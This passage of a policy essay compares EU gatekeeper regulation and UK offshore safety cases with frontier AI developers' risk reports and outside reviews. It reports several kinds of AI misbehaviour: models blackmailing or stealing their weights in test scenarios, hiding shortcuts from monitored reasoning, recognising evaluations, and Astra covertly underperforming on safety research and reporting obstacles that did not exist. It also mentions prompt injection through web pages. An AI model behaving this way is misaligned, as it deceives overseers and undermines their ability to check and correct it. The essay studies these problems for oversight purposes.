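| Features covered | Thirteen | Twelve |
| Five of the most powerful features | Open to rival assistants | Google may require certification first |
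| Main deadline | Early 2027 | August 1, 2027; a year later for letting several assistants listen for wake words at once |
| Progress reports | Versions of all five kinds for publication | Version of one kind for publication; others only if the Commission asks |
| Technical means | Often a specified programming interface | More often a result, which Google may achieve in its own way |

The dropped feature was a separate duty on "proactive suggestions," such as showing a flight number when a friend asks about it. Rivals can still offer such suggestions through another feature, so they lose less than it may seem. The Commission itself counts eleven features in the final decision, apparently because it treats access to Google's own apps, such as Gmail and Maps, as part of a broader feature.

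### Google as the judge of its rivals

The five restricted features let an assistant read data stored by other apps, follow the user's context, perform tasks within apps, operate apps on its own by imitating a person's taps, and change the phone's settings. The security objection to opening them is serious, because an assistant with these powers could read private messages or send money. It could be dangerous even if its maker is honest, since attackers can hide instructions in a web page or an email, and a badly protected assistant may follow them as though they came from its user. The user's consent offers little protection because few people can judge how well an assistant resists such attacks.

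The final decision therefore lets Google set eligibility conditions for these features. Google must publish a draft by February 1, 2027, for comment from the Commission and other companies, and the final conditions by May 1. It must then decide each application within four weeks. The conditions must be objective and treat companies equally, and Google may not add commercial demands.

According to the European Commission, Google and independent third parties will certify assistants. But Wolters Kluwer points out that Google approves those third parties, can revoke a certificate, and appoints the body that hears appeals. Google can also suspend a certified assistant if it has "a consistent body of evidence" that the assistant may cause serious and immediate harm. Google therefore has a large part in deciding whether to exclude rival assistants, even though it gains the most from their exclusion.

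This is in tension with the Apple decision, in which the Commission wrote that a gatekeeper could not have discretion over which companies benefit from interoperability. Apple could not exclude companies merely because it did not trust them, since nobody outside Apple could verify its judgment. Google's conditions may cover whether an assistant is "adequately hardened against key agentic risks" and whether its developer keeps up with new vulnerabilities. Both conditions are sensible, but neither has a test that two examiners would be sure to score the same way.

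The Commission may have concluded that an assistant able to operate a whole phone is riskier than a pair of headphones. Wolters Kluwer considers this the more likely explanation. That would justify screening, but it does not explain why Google should control so much of it. A certifier that Google could neither choose nor dismiss would address most of the security objection with less risk of abuse.

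Requiring results instead of specified interfaces raises a similar problem, because compliance becomes harder to check. A rival's assistant needs a small sound model that listens for its wake word. The draft required Google to create or open a programming interface, a documented set of commands, through which developers could register this model. The final text requires only that developers be able to register it. Google can now choose the cheapest method that works, as the necessity step favors. But anyone can test a documented interface from outside, whereas the Commission will have to run its own comparisons to find out whether some other method leaves rivals as well served as Gemini.

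### The complaint that the duties are unclear

Gatekeepers object to having to prove that they comply with duties whose meaning is still unsettled. Cisnal de Ugarte, Fleischer and Hickey make the fullest case for this view in *The Digital Markets Act* (2025), a study funded by the technology industry group CCIA Europe. They argue that Parliament and the Council wrote general duties for very different businesses and expected companies to apply them without further instructions, which has proved impossible for most of the duties. The company must prove compliance, but the Commission decides what each duty means and may decline to explain it in advance. They recommend guidelines that describe compliant conduct, and a presumption of compliance if the Commission takes no action for a certain period.

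In *The institutional framework of the Digital Markets Act*, Tzanaki and Nowag (2026) note a further difficulty: a company that asks for a specification must keep complying while it waits. It can therefore be in breach of a duty while asking what the duty requires. Without this rule, any company could postpone its obligations by asking for a specification.

Gatekeepers can formally ask the Commission to specify what a duty requires, but none had done so when Feasey and colleagues wrote their study. The researchers interviewed 21 organizations between September 2024 and February 2025, including three gatekeepers and 14 businesses that depend on them. The gatekeepers complained of too little guidance, yet all three preferred informal talks. The researchers suggest that a published decision might be less favorable to a company than a private understanding, and that the Commission would find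 it harder to overlook a failure to comply with one. A gatekeeper may also have expected the Commission to refuse a request. Many of the businesses thought it was fairly clear what the gatekeepers had to do, or at least that some of what they were doing was not allowed.

This reply is strong but incomplete. The businesses had an interest in a strict reading, just as the gatekeepers had an interest in a vague one, and three gatekeepers is a small sample. The Commission also has reason to be reluctant, because it may be unable to change its mind later if it approves a measure while the company still knows much more than the Commission does. Feasey and colleagues make the sensible proposal that a company should supply trial evidence of how a measure performs in exchange for guidance on it. Similarly, an AI developer could get an early opinion on a safeguard by handing over the results of serious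 attempts to defeat it.

The presumption of compliance would be a mistake for safety measures. If a regulator with a small staff has not objected to a safeguard for a year, the most likely reason may be that nobody has examined it.

### Who would notice a weak safeguard

The Commission learned much of what it knew about Apple from Apple's competitors. A headphone maker can quickly discover that its product doesn't switch automatically to an incoming call, and can prove it by comparing its headphones with Apple's. It complains because it is losing sales. Feasey and colleagues conclude that the Commission depends on such businesses to make up for knowing less than gatekeepers do.

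Political scientists call this "fire alarm" oversight, because officials respond when someone else reports trouble. In "police patrol" oversight, officials look for trouble themselves, which takes more resources. Relying on outside reports is imperfect even under the DMA. Some businesses fear that a gatekeeper will retaliate if they complain, and some told the interviewers that their information went into a "black box." Wolters Kluwer criticizes the Google decision partly because publishing fewer reports gives outsiders less to react to.

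Headphone makers have a reason to complain when Apple does too little, but no similar group would complain about a weak safeguard on an AI model. Someone who gets help with a pathogen from a chatbot will not report it, and other users have no reason to find out that the chatbot would give that help. Ordinary users do notice a safeguard that is too strict, such as a filter that blocks a biology student's homework. A safety regulator that relied on complaints would therefore hear mostly from people who wanted weaker safeguards.

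Google's certification scheme will have the same imbalance on a small scale. A developer whose assistant is wrongly rejected will protest within days, but if Google certifies an assistant that a hidden instruction can hijack, no competitor loses anything, and users may not find out until someone has robbed them. Google has some reason to be careful, because people will blame Android, but the people who usually report problems under the DMA are of little help here.

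Rival AI developers could fill part of the gap. They have the skill to test a competitor's public model and might be glad to report a failure. But they can't examine its unreleased models or the security of its weights, and they may not want to encourage officials to scrutinize the whole industry more closely. Academic researchers and watchdog groups face the same limits on access. Employees know the most, but they also have the most to lose by speaking. A regulator would probably have to do much of the investigating itself, with its own testers and a legal right to use the models, and pay outsiders to investigate as well. This is affordable because there are few frontier developers.

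A safety regulator would also need something to compare a safeguard with. Under the DMA, the gatekeeper's own product is the standard, but a developer's model contains no better version of the safeguard it lacks. The nearest substitute is another developer's practice. The Commission already assigns some staff to follow a single duty across several gatekeepers, and one gatekeeper told the interviewers that officials had benchmarked it against others. A safety regulator could do the same and ask why one developer lacks a protection that a competitor has used successfully for a year. This works only if some developer has a good safeguard, and for the newest dangers perhaps none does.

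Even if a regulator found the weakness quickly, delay would be a problem. The six-month limit on decisions is much shorter than Australia's 19 months, but it covers only the writing of the order. Apple's last deadline falls in June 2027, more than two years after the decision and more than three after the duty began to apply. A delay that long may be tolerable for headphones, but not for a dangerous model. The DMA allows interim measures in urgent breach cases, and an AI safety law modeled on Article 8 would need to allow them too.

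## The offshore operator's duty to show that risk is low enough

Apple could keep selling iPhones while it worked to meet the European Commission's deadlines, but an oil company in British waters cannot pump oil from a new platform until it has written a safety case and the regulator has accepted it. A safety case is a structured argument, backed by evidence, that the platform is safe enough for its stated use. AI developers have begun to adopt the format. Offshore operators have had this duty since the 1990s, long enough to reveal some of its strengths and weaknesses.

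### From detailed rules to safety cases

On July 6, 1988, night-shift workers on Piper Alpha, a North Sea platform run by Occidental Petroleum, started a pump without knowing that the day shift had removed its safety valve for maintenance. The pump leaked gas, which exploded, and 167 people died. The government appointed a Scottish judge, Lord Cullen, to hold a public inquiry. In his report of November 1990, he blamed the company's faulty training and safety procedures (Los Angeles Times, 1990) and sharply criticized the Department of Energy's safety inspectors (Oil & Gas Journal, 1990).

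Until then, British law had mostly set detailed rules for offshore equipment and construction, and the department that enforced them was also responsible for developing the North Sea's oil. A rule about valves does little good if one shift doesn't tell the next that a valve is missing. Lord Cullen made 106 recommendations, according to JPT's *Process safety thirty years after Piper Alpha disaster*. He wanted each operator to work out how its own installation could fail and show how it would prevent that. He also wanted the Health and Safety Executive (HSE), which already regulated large industrial plants on land, to take over enforcement from the department.

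Barrell (1992), the head of HSE's offshore division, observed in *Control of Major Hazards Offshore* that it often takes a major accident to draw attention to shortcomings in the rules. The government issued the first safety case regulations in 1992. Companies had until November 1993 to submit safety cases for existing installations, and after November 1995 they could not operate an installation without an accepted case.

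### How the regulator accepts, refuses or suspends a case

The current rules are *The Offshore Installations (Offshore Safety Directive) (Safety Case etc.) Regulations 2015*. For oil and gas, HSE and the Secretary of State act jointly as the regulator. A new production platform goes through these steps:

1. The operator writes the case. It must demonstrate that the operator has identified every hazard that could cause a major accident, assessed how likely and how serious each accident would be, and chosen suitable measures against it. It must also demonstrate that the operator's management and audits are adequate.
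2. An independent verifier examines the parts of the platform on which safety depends, and the operator must keep a record of the verifier's reservations.
3. The operator submits the case at least six months before it plans to start.
4. The regulator accepts or refuses the case. Without acceptance, the platform may not operate.
5. The operator must then follow the case, get acceptance for any material change to it, and review it thoroughly at least every five years.

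The regulator can reopen a safety case it has accepted. It can direct the operator to revise particular matters, but it must explain why each revision is necessary and allow at least 28 days. If it doesn't accept the operator's revision, it can suspend the whole case, and the installation must then stop operating. It can also halt an installation immediately by notifying the operator that the measures proposed in its case are inadequate. The operator can appeal to the Secretary of State, but the decision stands during the appeal.

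Inspectors have separate powers under the Health and Safety at Work etc. Act 1974. An improvement notice requires a company to correct a breach of the law by a set date. A prohibition notice stops an activity that involves a risk of serious injury, at once if necessary. In either notice, the inspector may direct the company to take particular measures, and may let it choose among several. British inspectors can therefore order a replacement measure, though they need to do so less often than one might expect. An idle platform earns nothing, so an operator whose case the regulator has refused has a strong reason to submit a better one quickly, whereas a company regulated under the Digital Markets Act usually benefits from delay.

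Section 40 of the 1974 Act also puts the burden of proof on the operator in court. If accused of failing to do what was reasonably practicable, it must prove that it could not reasonably have done more. Breaking the safety case regulations is a crime with a maximum sentence of two years in prison. An operator who departs from the accepted safety case has a defense if following it would have endangered people and there was no time to revise it.

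### When a precaution costs too much

Offshore operators must reduce risk to "as low as reasonably practicable" (ALARP). The usual reading of that phrase comes from *Edwards v National Coal Board* (1949), a case about a miner killed by a fall in an underground roadway. The Coal Mines Act 1911 required the owner to make the roof and sides of such roads secure. The owner could escape liability only by proving that doing so was not reasonably practicable, as CASCAIDr's *Edwards v National Coal Board* (2017) explains.

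Lord Justice Asquith said the owner must weigh the risk against the money, time and trouble needed to avert it. The owner is excused only if there is a "gross disproportion" between them, which means the risk must be insignificant compared with the sacrifice, not merely smaller than it.

This is more demanding than the last step of the EU's proportionality test, which doesn't deliberately favor either side. EU lawyers might be surprised that HSE also requires the operator to adopt whichever measure, or combination of measures, leaves the least risk, among those whose costs are not grossly disproportionate. The operator may not choose a much cheaper option that protects people less well. But the two approaches are more similar than they seem, because the EU's necessity step compares only measures that would achieve the aim, and HSE counts only the costs needed to make a measure work, not the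 extra cost of a deluxe version.

HSE's guidance limits what an operator can count as the cost of a safety measure. A company cannot argue that it is unable to afford the measure, since that would let financially weak firms run more dangerous platforms. It must subtract any savings the measure brings. Oil left in the ground during repairs does not count as lost production, because the company can pump it later, so the company can claim little more than the cost of the delay. But HSE accepts that, in the rare case where a business could not exist without a particular design, the regulator may have to allow the design and ask how to make it safer.

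Most decisions are made without this calculation, because inspectors usually compare a company's precautions with established good practice. A company cannot use cost-benefit analysis to justify departing from that practice unless its alternative is at least as effective. HSE warns, however, that good practice is especially likely to leave gaps for the kinds of hazards that require safety cases, so the calculation matters most for those hazards, even though there is less experience to base it on.

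The legal foundation is also weaker than its frequent use suggests. SHP's *Legislation and proportionality* notes that Edwards was a personal injury claim, not a criminal case, and came 25 years before the 1974 Act. HSE acknowledges that no court has given authoritative guidance on how large a disproportion must be to count as gross. Under HSE's rules of thumb, a cost can be up to 3 times the benefit where workers are at risk, and 2 to 10 times where the public is, before it counts as grossly disproportionate. HSE's *Cost Benefit Analysis (CBA) checklist* describes a factor above 10 as unlikely in its example of an explosion that would kill 20 people.

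### The same two measures at three levels of risk

Suppose that an accident would kill N people and has a chance p of happening each year. A measure that eliminates the risk for T years prevents N × p × T statistical deaths. If V is the value of preventing one death and D the disproportion factor, the operator must adopt the measure unless its cost exceeds

D × V × N × p × T.

Suppose, using invented numbers, that an accident would kill 100 people on a platform with 25 years left to run, and that its chance of happening is 1 in 2,500 a year. Eliminating the risk would prevent one statistical death (100 × 1/2,500 × 25). Let V be £2 million, a little below the £2,264,000 that HSE's *Appraisal values or 'unit costs'* gives as the cost to society of a fatal injury. Let D be 10, the top of the usual range. The operator must then spend up to £20 million to eliminate the risk.

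Suppose a safety measure would prevent one death, and preventing that death is valued at £2 million. If the measure costs £4 million, an ordinary cost-benefit test would reject it, but ALARP requires it, even if the operator may refuse any measure that costs more than three times its benefit. If the measure costs £40 million, which is 20 times the benefit, the operator may refuse it.

Now suppose that nobody knows the chance of the accident to within a factor of ten in either direction, a hundredfold range.

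| Yearly chance of the accident | Statistical deaths prevented | Most the operator must spend | £4 million measure | £40 million measure |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 in 25,000 | 0.1 | £2 million | Not required | Not required |
| 1 in 2,500 | 1 | £20 million | Required | Not required |
| 1 in 250 | 10 | £200 million | Required | Required |

The law and the two measures are the same in every row, but an honest engineer would refuse both measures if they believed the first row and install both if they believed the last. To settle the argument about the cheaper measure, the regulator would need to know whether the chance is above or below 1 in 12,500.

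Operating experience narrows the range of risk estimates slowly. If 200 similar platforms ran for ten years without this accident, the estimate in the last row would be almost impossible to believe, because at that rate we would expect about eight accidents. But a clean record would be unsurprising under either of the other estimates, with a chance of about 45 percent if the yearly risk is 1 in 2,500 and 92 percent if it is 1 in 25,000. The dispute over the £4 million measure would therefore remain open.

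HSE counts this uncertainty against the operator. It notes in its checklist that some estimates may be off by a factor of three or more. Unless the operator has already used the most cautious figure, a cost that exceeds the limit by less than that factor is not compelling evidence that the measure is unreasonable. The £40 million measure costs only twice its limit, so even a threefold uncertainty would undermine the operator's refusal. With the range in the table, the operator could not safely refuse any measure that cost less than £200 million.

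That is a sensible way to treat modest uncertainty, and it gives the operator a reason to collect better data. But when the uncertainty is very large, the outcome depends almost entirely on who bears the burden of proof, and very little on weighing cost against risk. If the true chance were 1 in 25,000, preventing a tenth of a death would cost £200 million, which is £2 billion per life saved. A regulator that always assumed the worst would order many such measures, while one that waited for proof would have missed the case in the last row.

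### Whether safety cases made platforms safer

HSE's *An interim evaluation of the Offshore Installation (Safety Case) Regulations 1992* (1995) provides the fullest early evidence. Companies submitted all 216 cases for existing installations on time. By the end of March 1995, HSE had accepted 89 of them, fewer than the 118 it had planned to finish assessing by then.

HSE's assessors had also sent companies 588 formal notes about problems that would or might prevent acceptance. In a small sample of all its notes, about 10 percent led to tangible improvements, such as new equipment or significant changes in management, and the rest led only to clearer explanations or more information. Among the improvements, one company replaced six mooring lines on a floating platform, and others added fire protection or changed valves, at costs from about £10,000 to £8 million. The owner of one drilling rig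 could not show that its risks were tolerable and would not commit to upgrading it. The owner withdrew the case and stopped offering the rig in Britain.

Counting the notes probably understates the effect, because a company that expects experts to read its case has a reason to fix problems before they do. HSE tried to capture the whole effect by comparing the risks that operators calculated before and after their planned improvements. On 13 installations, expected deaths fell from 4 a year to 1.19, a drop of about 70 percent.

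That figure is weaker evidence than it looks because it is a forecast calculated by the operators and their contractors, not a count of accidents. The 13 installations, which HSE chose because their safety cases contained usable numbers, held only about 8 percent of the offshore workforce. Three old platforms accounted for 82 percent of the improvement. On the other ten, calculated deaths fell by roughly half, and on one of those they did not fall at all. HSE was also evaluating its own program.

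The forecast also cannot be used to separate the effect of the regulations from that of everything else that followed Piper Alpha. By the end of 1995, the industry had spent or committed between £2.3 billion and £2.6 billion in response to the disaster, and researchers at Aberdeen University attributed only about half of that to safety cases. Of the 21 companies they surveyed, nine said the regulations had directly influenced how they managed safety. Most of the others gave more credit to Lord Cullen's report. But companies that acted on the report may also have been preparing for the regulations it recommended, so the survey does not show how much the legal duty added.

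Workers and managers mostly approved of the safety case requirement. In a survey of 1,102 offshore workers, 72 percent felt more confident that companies were managing the risks because every installation would need an accepted safety case. Almost a quarter wrongly believed that a safety case was a set of instructions from HSE. Managers complained of paperwork, and some doubted the risk calculations, particularly when these contradicted their own experience. They also feared a return to detailed rules, because the government was adding regulations on fires and explosions to support the safety cases.

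Safety cases may well have saved lives offshore, but this evidence cannot show how many. The question has been hard to answer in other industries too. In *Safety Cases* (2020), Habli and colleagues were still asking when safety cases work and which research methods could show it.

### A safety case that missed the fire

On September 2, 2006, a Royal Air Force Nimrod reconnaissance aircraft caught fire over Afghanistan after fuel leaked onto a hot pipe. It exploded, killing all 14 people aboard. A safety case completed the year before had concluded that the aircraft was safe. Charles Haddon-Cave led the inquiry, and his *Nimrod Review* (2009) is the best-known account of how a safety case can go wrong.

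BAE Systems, the manufacturer, drew up the case with a team from the Ministry of Defence, and QinetiQ acted as independent adviser, according to the Business & Human Rights Resource Centre's *The Nimrod Review*. The work took nearly four years and cost more than £400,000. The London Review of Books' *Normalisation of deviance* quotes Haddon-Cave's verdict that the case "missed the key dangers." The people involved had assumed that the aircraft was safe because it had flown for 30 years, so they looked for evidence to support that assumption.

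Haddon-Cave (2017) reports in *Zen and the Art of Safety Case Maintenance in the Post-Nimrod World* that the engineers and crews who maintained and flew the aircraft had no part in writing its safety case, and that few knew it existed. Officials signed it off during a slide presentation, although 40 percent of the risks were still open or inadequately controlled, including the one that later destroyed the aircraft. Someone reading the list of open risks could have objected without advanced mathematics. The case did not address the lack of a fire suppression system in a compartment where fuel ran close to very hot pipes.

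Haddon-Cave found similar faults in military safety cases generally. Consultants wrote long documents in obscure language, partly to justify their bills, and gave trivial hazards as much attention as catastrophic ones. Auditors checked the process but not the substance. A former railway inspector had made a similar criticism to Lord Cullen's inquiry into the 1999 Ladbroke Grove train crash, saying that auditors tended to chase paper trails and seldom asked whether the safety case itself was adequate. The audit that Illinois will require of AI developers would likewise check only whether a company followed its plan, not whether the plan was adequate.

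The *Nimrod Review* nonetheless recommended keeping safety cases, with several changes:

- Call them "risk cases," so that writers would have to explain how they were managing danger instead of assuming safety.
- Have the armed forces and their regulator write them, not outside companies.
- Give the people who fly and maintain the equipment a major role.
- Keep one concise case and one list of risks for each type of aircraft, and update them throughout its life.
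- Make each case short, readable and proportionate to the danger.

In response to the review, the government created an independent regulator, the Military Aviation Authority (MAA). The MAA's *5 years on from Haddon-Cave* (2014) reports that the government accepted 80 of the review's 84 recommendations. The four it rejected included the new name, "risk case". That rejection probably mattered little, because a consultant can pad a risk case just as easily. Involving the crews and setting up an independent regulator dealt more directly with what had gone wrong.

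The offshore system already had some of these protections. HSE was independent of the oil companies, could refuse a case, and required operators to consult their workers' safety representatives. But most operators had hired contractors to do their risk calculations. Many were bringing the work in-house by 1995, but few ordinary workers had helped prepare a case. Requiring a regulator's acceptance makes it riskier for a company to submit a case that is only paperwork, but the regulator could still overlook a missing fire extinguisher in a document hundreds of pages long.

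### What the regulator can draw on

Offshore regulation works as well as it does partly because of accident data, knowledge of how installations fail, and expert inspectors, all of which have little to do with how the law is worded.

Oil companies have decades of records on leaks, fires, collisions and failed equipment. Total disasters are rare, but the smaller failures that lead to them happen often enough to be counted. An engineer can estimate how often a valve sticks and how often a gas detector misses a leak, then combine the two estimates. This works less well when one event, such as a flood or a badly run shift, disables both safeguards. The data also have gaps, and in 1995 HSE was still questioning whether the industry's figures and models for ship collisions were good enough.

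Most of the ways an installation can fail are familiar, such as blowouts, broken moorings, flooded hulls, and fires that cut people off from the lifeboats. The duty to identify "all hazards" that could cause a major accident is therefore realistic, because inspectors can compare an operator's list with what has happened elsewhere. But the Nimrod case shows that a company can know about a hazard and leave it unresolved. A regulator has to check what the operator did about each hazard, and a complete list can distract from that.

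Inspectors need enough technical knowledge to disagree with the operator. In the sample that HSE analyzed, about 45 percent of its notes concerned engineering and 40 percent concerned the analysis of hazards and risks, with only a small share about management systems. On two drilling rigs, the assessors found that the equipment for removing gas from drilling fluid did not meet British standards. One owner installed a new unit and the other modified the old one. The assessors could insist on these changes without inventing a safeguard because the standard already existed and they could tell when equipment did not meet it.

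## What frontier developers can show in their risk reports

HSE's inspectors could apply standards to drilling equipment, but AI developers have no comparable standard for a safe model and only a few years' experience of building capable ones. They have begun to publish documents in which they argue that particular models are safe enough, and some have let outsiders check the argument. A duty to demonstrate compliance makes sense for frontier AI only if such documents can be credible.

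### The proposal to borrow the safety case

Buhl, Sett and colleagues (2024), in *Safety cases for frontier AI*, proposed that developers write a safety case before major decisions such as releasing a model. It would have four parts:

- **Objectives:** what "safe enough" means. Their illustration sets the limit at a 1 in 10 million chance per year of causing an event that kills at least 1,000 people.
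- **Arguments:** why the model meets the objectives, for example because it is not capable enough to cause such an event even if it tried.
- **Evidence:** test results, reports by outside experts who attacked the model, and forecasts of how much users could improve it.
- **Scope:** who may use the model, with what safeguards, and when the developer must write a new case.

A safety plan covers all of a company's models, while a safety case covers one model and must also justify the plan. A developer whose plan relied on a single multiple-choice biology exam would have to explain why passing it keeps the risk acceptable. Reviewers would start by assuming that the model is unsafe.

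Buhl and colleagues admitted that the methods for making safety cases were at an early stage, that developers and regulators lacked the staff to review them, and that nobody knew how to assure the safety of much more dangerous systems. For 2024 models, they expected developers to argue that the model was not capable enough to do great harm. That argument is the easiest to support, but it stops working as models become more capable.

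### Anthropic's case for Claude Opus 4

In October 2025 Anthropic published a pilot report on its model Claude Opus 4, which Bowman, Wagner and colleagues (2025), in *Anthropic's Pilot Sabotage Risk Report*, described as practice for possible future obligations under the company's safety plan. The report dealt with sabotage, meaning harmful actions that the model takes on its own against its developer's intentions and that contribute to a later catastrophe. It left out people misusing the model. Anthropic (2025) concluded that the risk was "very low, but not completely negligible," and rested this on three general claims:

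1. Opus 4 is unreliable at very complex tasks, especially those that need more than tens of minutes of independent work.
2. On complex tasks, it cannot reliably hide its reasoning or cover its tracks, even when asked to.
3. It is unlikely to have dangerous goals that persist from one conversation to the next.

If the first two claims are true, a model attempting an elaborate plot would probably reveal itself. If the third is true, the model would not keep committing small acts of sabotage across thousands of unconnected tasks. The three claims give little assurance against a single, simple harmful act, so Anthropic also examined nine routes to catastrophe and rated how much reassurance it had about each.

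| Route | What the model would have to do | Reassurance from its apparent lack of bad goals | Reassurance from monitoring |
|---|---|---|---|
| Doing poor work throughout safety research | Many simple acts | Strong | Weak |
| Tampering with a few important safety experiments | A few difficult acts | Moderate | Moderate |
| Copying itself elsewhere and operating alone | A few difficult acts | Moderate | Strong |
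| Leaking Anthropic's secrets | A few simple acts | Moderate | Weak |

To support the second claim, Anthropic's researchers gave Opus 4 an ordinary task along with a secret harmful one, and checked whether an automated monitor would notice. The model did badly, and when it reasoned in writing before acting, it could not avoid mentioning the secret task. The researchers acknowledged that they might have drawn out more ability with more effort.

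For the third claim, they relied mainly on an audit that used well over a dozen kinds of test and hundreds of hours of human conversation with the model. In extreme invented scenarios, Opus 4 sometimes tried to blackmail people or steal its own weights, but it nearly always described openly what it was doing. The auditors found no sign of hidden, lasting goals. Similar methods had caught the bad behavior in two models that researchers had trained to misbehave.

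Anthropic was least able to rule out leaks, which it also considered the route furthest from direct catastrophe. It put Opus 4 in 11 scenarios where the model discovered severe wrongdoing at a fictional AI company, ran each one ten times, and saw no leaks. Even if the 110 runs were independent, that result is compatible with a leak rate of up to about 2.7 percent in scenarios of this kind. Anthropic admitted that its methods came nowhere near ruling out rare misbehavior within a single conversation. It gave no numerical estimate of the overall risk because it did not think it understood the routes well enough to agree on one.

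### What METR saw, and where it disagreed

METR reviewed the report over about two months and received far more information than the public did. According to METR's *Review of the Anthropic Summer 2025 Pilot Sabotage Risk Report* (2025), Anthropic gave it the unredacted text, a critical review by an internal team, samples of raw test data, and the evidence behind an earlier decision about the model's capabilities. METR also sent Anthropic a checklist of assumptions to confirm, such as that the company had not trained the model to appear less capable than it was.

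METR agreed that the risk of catastrophic sabotage was very low, but disagreed with some of the reasoning, mainly about concealment. Anthropic had argued that a model could hide bad motives only by working out a strategy, which would probably show up in its written reasoning. METR replied that concealment might be simple, even instinctive, if training had taught the model not to mention certain things. The claim about complex tasks would then offer no protection, and the audit would be less reliable. METR also thought the two deliberately flawed models had been too easy to catch to show much about subtler cases. It still considered hidden misalignment unlikely, partly because Opus 4 was not very capable.

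The most useful result of the review was a correction to one of Anthropic's answers. A checklist item asked whether training had put pressure on the model's written reasoning, for example by penalizing it for expressing harmful thoughts. Such a penalty can teach a model to stop writing the thoughts down while still acting on them. Anthropic first answered that the pressure was negligible. When METR asked for details, Anthropic looked again and found that the pressure might not have been negligible. The company blamed internal miscommunication, revised parts of the report, and changed how it trained later models.

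This error reached an outside reviewer without anyone being dishonest. Anthropic's staff were mistaken about how their own company had trained its model, and a reader of the finished report could not have detected the mistake. The episode is good evidence that outside review can work, but METR had to rely on Anthropic's word for a lot. It could not verify the estimates of how much computing power was used for the model. To check for misrepresentation, it wanted to interview employees who had not seen the company's answers, but it had managed only one such interview by publication. Anthropic could also review METR's text for confidential information before publication, although it made no changes.

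### How the 2026 reports differ

Anthropic repeated the exercise for Claude Opus 4.6 in February 2026. METR (2026) reviewed the February 11 version and a March 3 revision, and published both reviews with an account of the differences. METR's *Review of the Anthropic Sabotage Risk Report* (2026), which covers the March version, found the evidence generally clear but called for more analysis in places. With both reviews public, outsiders can see what changed between drafts, which they mostly could not do with the pilot.

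Anthropic also began to cover more kinds of risk. Its February 2026 Risk Report included a section on models automating AI research. METR's *Updated Review of "Risks from automated R&D" section* (2026) criticized that section for relying on a kind of survey answer that is hard to calibrate. METR also objected that AI could greatly speed up research, and so increase the danger, before fully automating it. The section covered only Opus 4.6 and less capable models, so it did not apply to Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview, which shows that even a careful report can be out of date for a company's newest model by the time a review of it is finished.

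Google's *Gemini 4 Argon Safety & Security Report* (2026) covers weapons, cyberattacks, manipulation and loss of control, and sets out the key assumptions behind its loss-of-control assessment. This is good practice because an assessor can go straight to the assumptions. In his review *Gemini 4 Argon*, the newsletter writer Zvi Mowshowitz notes that the report runs to 217 pages and that Google could not rule out that the model had reached several of its danger thresholds. He also complains that he often had no way to tell what a score meant.

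OpenAI's reports compare each model with its predecessor. In its overview of GPT-6 Astra, OpenAI reported that the model was less likely than GPT-5.6 Sol to break security and safety restrictions, but could evade monitors of its written reasoning when researchers told it to try. Such a comparison can show that a model is better than the last one without showing that either is safe enough.

METR has also tried assessing companies instead of models. Its *Frontier Risk Report (February–March 2026)* (2026) examined the risk from AI agents that Anthropic, Google DeepMind, Meta and OpenAI use internally. Assessing companies avoids starting over with each model release and also covers unreleased models.

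The main change since the pilot is that the argument from inability has weakened. In 2025, Anthropic could say that its model made clear errors on tasks longer than tens of minutes. In July 2026, OpenAI's *Safety and alignment in an era of long-horizon models* described a model built for long tasks, whose persistence gave it more opportunities to take unwanted actions. Developers of such models have to argue that their safeguards work or that the models will not misuse their abilities, and both claims are harder to support than inability.

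### What a duty to demonstrate safety would need

A legal duty to demonstrate safety is worth having only under four conditions:

1. The developer makes a claim that someone could check and find false.
2. The evidence would look different if the model were unsafe.
3. An assessor has enough access, skill and independence to find the flaw.
4. The developer faces a consequence if the demonstration fails.

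### Whether anyone can check the claim

A claim that risk is "very low but not negligible" is hard to disprove, and testing cannot support numerical claims at the levels that matter. If *n* independent trials produce no failures, we can be 95 percent confident only that the failure rate is below about 3/*n*, which is 0.3 percent for a thousand trials. To support the illustrative limit of 1 in 10 million a year by observation alone, a developer would need about 30 million years of use without a failure. Offshore engineers can estimate low failure rates by combining the known rates for separate parts, but nobody has such figures for a model.

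Narrower claims are more promising. The claim that Opus 4 was unreliable beyond tens of minutes was specific enough for METR to reply that a very expensive setup might let the model complete hour-long software tasks. METR asked for the claim about concealment to be equally specific, for example by stating the length of task on which the model could not hide what it was doing. A developer could also claim that its monitors catch at least 99 percent of a set of sabotage attempts chosen by an assessor. Catching about 300 attempts without a miss would support that claim, but only for similar kinds of sabotage.

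This condition is the easiest of the four to meet, because a company can always state in advance which result would change its mind. The 2026 reports often fail to meet it, more for lack of explanation than for lack of science.

### Whether the evidence would change if the model were unsafe

Suppose, using invented numbers, that 10 percent of models like the one being tested are unsafe, and that safe models pass a test 99 percent of the time. If an unsafe model passes only 20 percent of the time, a pass lowers the chance that the model is unsafe from 10 percent to about 2 percent. If an unsafe model recognizes the test and behaves well, so that it passes 95 percent of the time, the developer can report the same score, but a pass lowers the chance only to 9.6 percent.

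By 2026 the second case had become a practical problem. In pre-release tests, Astra mentioned that it might be in an evaluation far more often than GPT-5.6 Sol did. Apollo Research, an outside evaluator, concluded that this made its own results much less informative, according to Transformer's *OpenAI claims GPT-6 Astra, launched on Thursday, is “the world’s most intelligent and aligned model”*. Anthropic had predicted in its pilot report that models in the fairly near future might be able to subvert many of its assessments.

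A developer's evidence can improve when its model's behavior does not. *Developing Gemini 4 Argon responsibly and safely* (Dragan and Popa, 2026) reports that Google accidentally let a penalty for taking shortcuts apply to a model's written reasoning during one training run. Shortcuts that the model openly discussed fell by 61 percent, but the share of shortcuts it took without mentioning them rose from 11.2 to 36.4 percent. The first figure alone would have made the training look successful. METR had asked Anthropic about this kind of training pressure a year earlier, and two leading developers had now put it on a model unintentionally.

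On November 4, 2026, OpenAI described a different problem in *Covert underperformance on safety research tasks*. Its researchers had noticed that when they used Astra for safety research, it sometimes abandoned working solutions or reported obstacles that did not exist. A Chinese news article, IT之家's *OpenAI 自曝 GPT-6 Astra 异常行为*, dates the first reports to August 20, two weeks before the model's launch. One researcher's project on measuring sabotage made no progress for days, then moved quickly after a switch to another model.

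To test whether Astra underperformed on safety research, OpenAI wrote two versions of the same coding problems, changing only the names, comments and documentation. One version looked like safety research and the other like research on making models more capable. Astra completed about 10 percent of the items on a hidden grading list in the safety version and about 16 percent in the other, according to the OpenAI text quoted in thezvi's *GPT-6 Astra Covertly Underperforms on Safety Research Tasks*. GPT-5.6 Sol showed essentially no gap between the two versions.

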